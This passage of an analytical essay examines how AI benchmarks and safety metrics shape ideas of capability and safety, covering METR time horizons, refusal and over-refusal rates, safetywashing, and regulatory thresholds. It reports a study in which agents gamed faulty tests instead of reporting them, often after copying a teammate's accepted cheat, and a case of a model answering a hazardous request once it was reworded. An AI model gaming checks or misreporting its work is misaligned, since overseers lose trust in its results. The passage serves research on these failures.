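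The individual values are also very uncertain. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The trend is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into about 12 or about 62.

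The chart has spread despite this. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang wrote that the chart introduced many people to the case that AI will be important. Nguyen and Fithian say it helped prompt campaigns for a slowdown in AI development, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They mention this in passing and don't test it, but if they are right, the chart has already affected politics.

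The time horizon may also have changed how people picture a model. Orr and Kang quote a headline saying that GPT-4 beat 90% of people in a very hard exam, which makes the model look like a student. The time horizon makes it look like an employee and encourages people to ask when it will be able to do a month's work. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in nine or ten months. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty might not hold for tasks that long. People may also talk about AI as an employee simply because it now does a lot of paid work, and it would be hard to separate that from the influence of the chart.

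METR's own staff still distinguish the measure from the goal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR can evidently describe abilities that the time horizon does not measure, so any fixation on the time horizon at METR is not advanced fixation.

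People who use the chart to make forecasts are more likely to be misled. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These are one commentator's calculations, but they show how far off someone could be if they took the time horizon as a definition of what AI can do at work. The gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because tasks inside a company are messier than METR's.

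### Would the abilities be there anyway?

One objection to this is that a model's capabilities don't depend on what anyone measures. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published the proof, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No mathematician knew the answer beforehand, as someone would for a benchmark question, and the proof would be just as correct if there were no leaderboards.

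Grill's partial answer is that capabilities are "situated accomplishments". What a model achieves depends on the people, prompts and tools around it, and users often have to work out how to get a good result. That is true, and the same model might well have failed with worse tools or less computing time. But this makes an ability depend on circumstances, which is different from depending on measurement.

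The objection works against the claim that benchmarks create abilities merely by naming them. It works less well against a more careful claim, because "capability" can mean what a model can do, what people call capability, or what developers are working towards, and benchmarks affect each differently.

Benchmarks most directly influence what people call capability. Google could present an MMLU score as "general" ability without changing anything about Gemini. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026) argues that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already assumes some theory of what it means to be capable. Even this influence has limits. Mathematicians could recognize the proof of a conjecture from 1991 as an achievement without a leaderboard.

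Benchmarks also influence what developers work towards, as Kalai and colleagues argue about accuracy tests, but developers can resist, as Netflix did. In 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10%. A team won the prize in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning system because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Netflix had also started streaming films by then, so it could see what people watched and relied less on their ratings. Although the competitors had organised years of work around the leaderboard, Netflix still knew what it wanted the recommendations for.

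Developers' goals can also influence which benchmarks they choose. A developer that has already decided to build a good programming model may choose programming benchmarks to advertise it. Baack and colleagues studied announcements, not the decisions behind them, so their data can't show whether the goal or the benchmark came first.

A benchmark can change what a model can do only if somebody acts on it, usually by training the model. A developer sees a low score and collects or builds practice tasks that resemble the test. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts these tasks many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. If this goes well, the model gets better at the practice tasks and perhaps at related ones. The new ability is real, and the benchmark is one of its causes. This is closer to the law school rankings, which helped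 produce the differences they reported, than to a model that raises its score by guessing.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Benchmarks may not be the cause of any such difference, because tasks whose answers a program can check are easy to train on as well as easy to turn into benchmarks. Developers would probably have trained their models on mathematics and code even without public leaderboards.

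The local smoothing proof fits both explanations. Mathematics appears in ten of the fifteen most popular benchmarks that Baack and colleagues list, so years of competition over scores may have pushed developers towards it. Computers can also check mathematical proofs, whether or not there is a benchmark for them.

A researcher could separate the two by comparing abilities that are equally easy to check, only some of which have a popular benchmark. METR's task of designing evaluations would be a good test case for abilities that are harder to check, since people have to judge the results. If it became a standard benchmark and models then improved at it much faster than at other work that needs human judgement, the researcher could reasonably attribute some of the improvement to the benchmark.

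## How metrics and thresholds shape what counts as AI safety

The simplest safety figure a developer can put in a model card is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer.

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the harmful set and 0% on the harmless set. A second model refuses 90 of the harmful requests and answers 95 of the harmless ones. The first model is safer by refusal rate alone, and in a narrow sense that's true, because a model that never answers can't give anyone dangerous instructions. It is also useless, so researchers built separate tests for over-refusal. Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) and found that models with better refusal scores tend to do worse on over-refusal.

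Some published metrics still reward a model that treats everything as dangerous. In R-Judge, a model labels records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records it finds). A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this score beats five of the 21 models they scored, all of which can tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

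Refusal rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku had similar refusal rates for requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%), but after this adjustment, in every 100,000 queries it would answer about one harmful request about self-harm and about seven involving hate or toxicity. The adjusted figure still leaves out how much damage each answer does, and only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity.

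### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI moved away from training its models mainly to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the change with two requests for the same information about igniting a firework composition from a distance. The company's o3 model fully answered the request written in neutral technical language and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Refusal training had taught o3 to judge the request, so changing the wording was enough to get the answer.

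The new method, safe completions, scores the response. During training, s measures how well a response keeps to the safety policy and h measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The reward is r = h × s, so a bare refusal no longer gets the highest reward, even when the request is harmful. With invented scores, a detailed and dangerous answer might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests a legitimate alternative might get a reward of 0.6.

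It is harder to say whether this changed the metric or the meaning of safety, because OpenAI also rewrote the policy on which the score is based. Under the old policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused prompts that asked for advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such requests. The new policy classifies a response as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but a grader applying the old policy might have marked it as a failure.

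A model trained on the new policy has an advantage when an automatic grader applies that policy, so Yuan and colleagues also asked people to judge responses to 2,000 prompts without showing them the policy. The raters considered 90% of the responses from GPT-5's reasoning model safe, compared with 85% for o3. Those models differ in many ways, so the better comparison is between two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Raters considered 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

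The safety gain in that second comparison is small, but the raters clearly had an idea of harm that didn't depend on OpenAI's policy, so refusal probably had not become the definition of safety. OpenAI's researchers could drop refusal because they still knew what it was for. But they changed what the word "safe" applies to, from a kind of request to a kind of answer, and that is a constitutive effect on content if it spreads, as it has to some extent. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers, describes a growing line of research that treats safety as a matter of outputs, though its own method keeps the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

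OpenAI's public vocabulary changed about a year after the training method. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists its main table of safety results under "Disallowed Content" and uses a metric called "not_unsafe". The GPT-5.6 card kept both names, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Safe Completions" and the metric "safe completion rate". Both metrics test much the same thing, whether the model broke OpenAI's policy, although the newer one explicitly covers actions too. A model that refused everything would score 100% on either, but OpenAI now plots the rate against helpfulness on legitimate requests, which would expose such a model. The renaming is a change of words, the first of Dahler-Larsen's three orders of change, while the new training method goes further.

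### When progress in capability counts as progress in safety

A safety score can also rise simply because the model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this is likely to happen. They used principal component analysis to combine the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, with more weight on the benchmarks that best separated the models. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

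| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Human oversight of very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Human oversight of very capable AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
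| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. GPQA's creators, for example, hoped it would support experiments on overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers, but developers now cite scores on its hardest questions as evidence of general knowledge and reasoning.

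When a safety benchmark correlates highly with capability, ordinary progress is easy to relabel as safety progress. If a company trains a larger model that gets more questions right, the model's TruthfulQA score goes up, and the company can report an advance in truthfulness without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, whether or not anyone means to mislead. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety metric. BBQ included that part as an ordinary question-answering exercise for comparison, and its correlation with capability is 76.8%.

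TruthfulQA may still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods may be safer in that respect, even if the improvement came from extra computing power. A benchmark that correlates with capability can also help compare two versions of the same model. For example, the Brier score, which rates a model's stated confidence, is the sum of a term for miscalibration and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across different models, accuracy dominates the score, and the correlation between the two is 95.5%. On a single model whose accuracy stays about the same, the score can still show which technique improves calibration. A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality, since a benchmark with random scores would have one too.

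The correlations also depend on which models the researchers chose. Ren, adamk and several other co-authors summarised the work in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024). A commenter called shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. In the replies, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show an intrinsic link and might not persist in later models, but he defended them as a first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow.

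Later studies support the warning for some safety benchmarks but not others. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies report, behaved more like a test of reasoning. But on *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models misuse dangerous tools, the correlation between general ability and safety was only about 0.10.

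Wang and colleagues showed that a safety score's correlation with a knowledge test can depend on the scoring formula, even when the safety test and the models' answers stay the same. On R-Judge, the correlation with the knowledge test MMLU was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when they counted only the safe ones. AgentHarm, another benchmark they used, gives a better safety score to an agent that completes less of a harmful task, so it doesn't separate agents that refuse from agents that try and fail. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models they compared on three benchmarks, and the worst score for recognising safe records on R-Judge. Incompetence may explain part of its AgentHarm result.

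Ren and colleagues' remedy could itself have a constitutive effect. They propose to define AI safety, for machine-learning research, as a set of goals empirically separable from general progress in capability. In the LessWrong summary, they add that the other properties can be left to capability researchers. If funders adopted this definition, work on truthfulness might stop counting as safety research because truthfulness correlates with general capability, even though false statements would still do as much harm. Something like this may have started on a small scale. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data and calls a group of benchmarks "safetywashing-proof", although Ren and colleagues had warned that a low correlation doesn't establish a benchmark's quality.

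### What a test of one agent leaves out

Even a score with none of these faults can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. In Yu and colleagues' review, 170 of the 210 benchmarks cover only risks that researchers already understood.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when AI agents can see one another's work. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass. They were told not to get round the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record, in which an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94%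 cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A developer who tested this model only as a single agent would have reported the 7%. But the gap isn't entirely due to teammates. The team instructions included a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, and when Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, 44% of agents cheated when the record showed none and 96% when it showed one. A better test of single agents would therefore have found much of the problem.

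These figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Several other models also copied cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

The "accepted" label works like a small indicator inside the experiment. When Vaid noted in the record that the test was faulty, the share of gpt-5.6-luna agents that copied the cheat fell only from 95% to 81%. People also adapt to measures they distrust, as law schools did with their rankings, but deans, unlike the agents, have reputations to protect. Vaid offers two simpler explanations for the agents' behavior: the label acts as permission, and the record shows them a method that works.

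The experiments reveal a problem with the metric's construct validity, because a buyer can't tell from one agent's score how a team will behave. They would be evidence of a constitutive effect if testing single agents had led developers to think of safety as a property of one model and to neglect teams. Vaid observes that researchers have mostly treated this kind of cheating as a property of a single model, but that may be only because large teams of agents are new.

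### Numbers with legal force

A metric can gain legal consequences when a legislature writes it into law. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra requirements, including testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents.

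A common estimate of training operations, which Ren and colleagues also use, is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens uses 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. The same model trained on 17 trillion tokens uses 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it. The two models might behave almost identically, but only the second is presumed to pose a systemic risk.

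Computing power is a reasonable rough sign of danger. In Ren and colleagues' data, models trained with more of it nearly always had more hazardous biological knowledge. They also scored better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA. More computing power can thus move a model into the EU's riskier category while improving the results that its developer reports as safety.

Defenders of the threshold can fairly reply that nobody mistakes it for risk itself. The Act defines systemic risk separately, in terms of large-scale harm. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. This answers the charge of advanced measure fixation, because people can still check the proxy against the goal, but it doesn't rule out weaker effects. The threshold is provisional, yet it still determines who must do the extra work, and a developer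 might plan a training run to stay under it. A cluster of models just below 10²⁵ would be a sign of such planning.

The Act's treatment of technical standards comes closer to letting a measure define the goal. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) explain that regulators presume a system meets a legal requirement if it meets the related officially recognised standard. Someone harmed by a compliant system may then struggle to show that it was defective. Roth and colleagues think the Act assumes that every requirement has an accurate metric, which is doubtful for something like fairness. They reviewed 74 research papers that measured such qualities. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the metric, but only 48 of the papers examined how this affected other measures. The presumption is rebuttable, so a critic can still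 argue that a system is unfair despite meeting the standard, but the critic now has to prove it.

American state laws set time frames more directly. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in The Paypers, large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York from January 2027, while California has allowed 15 days since January 2026. Within three days a company can usually say that something went wrong but may not know why, while fifteen days leaves some time to investigate. A company subject to both laws will probably organise its monitoring around the shorter deadline. Both deadlines suit sudden events, such as a theft of model weights, better than harm that builds up over months and has no obvious moment of discovery.

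Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Outsiders will then have a regular role in judging companies' safety work. How much this changes accountability will depend on whether auditors can question a company's safety plan or only check that the company followed it.

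### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades whole companies. A panel of outside experts marks each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

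An overall grade can hide that last result. A company could raise its average by publishing more documents while its plans for controlling such AI stayed weak. Readers who remember only the C+ might then come to see safety as something like good corporate disclosure. The institute makes this less likely by publishing the separate marks.

The grades alone can't show whether they have changed any company's behaviour. For example, the index takes account of whistleblowing policies, so a company that improves its policy may be responding to a poor mark. But California law has also required protections for whistleblowers since January 2026, and a company that improved its policy around then may just have been complying with the law.
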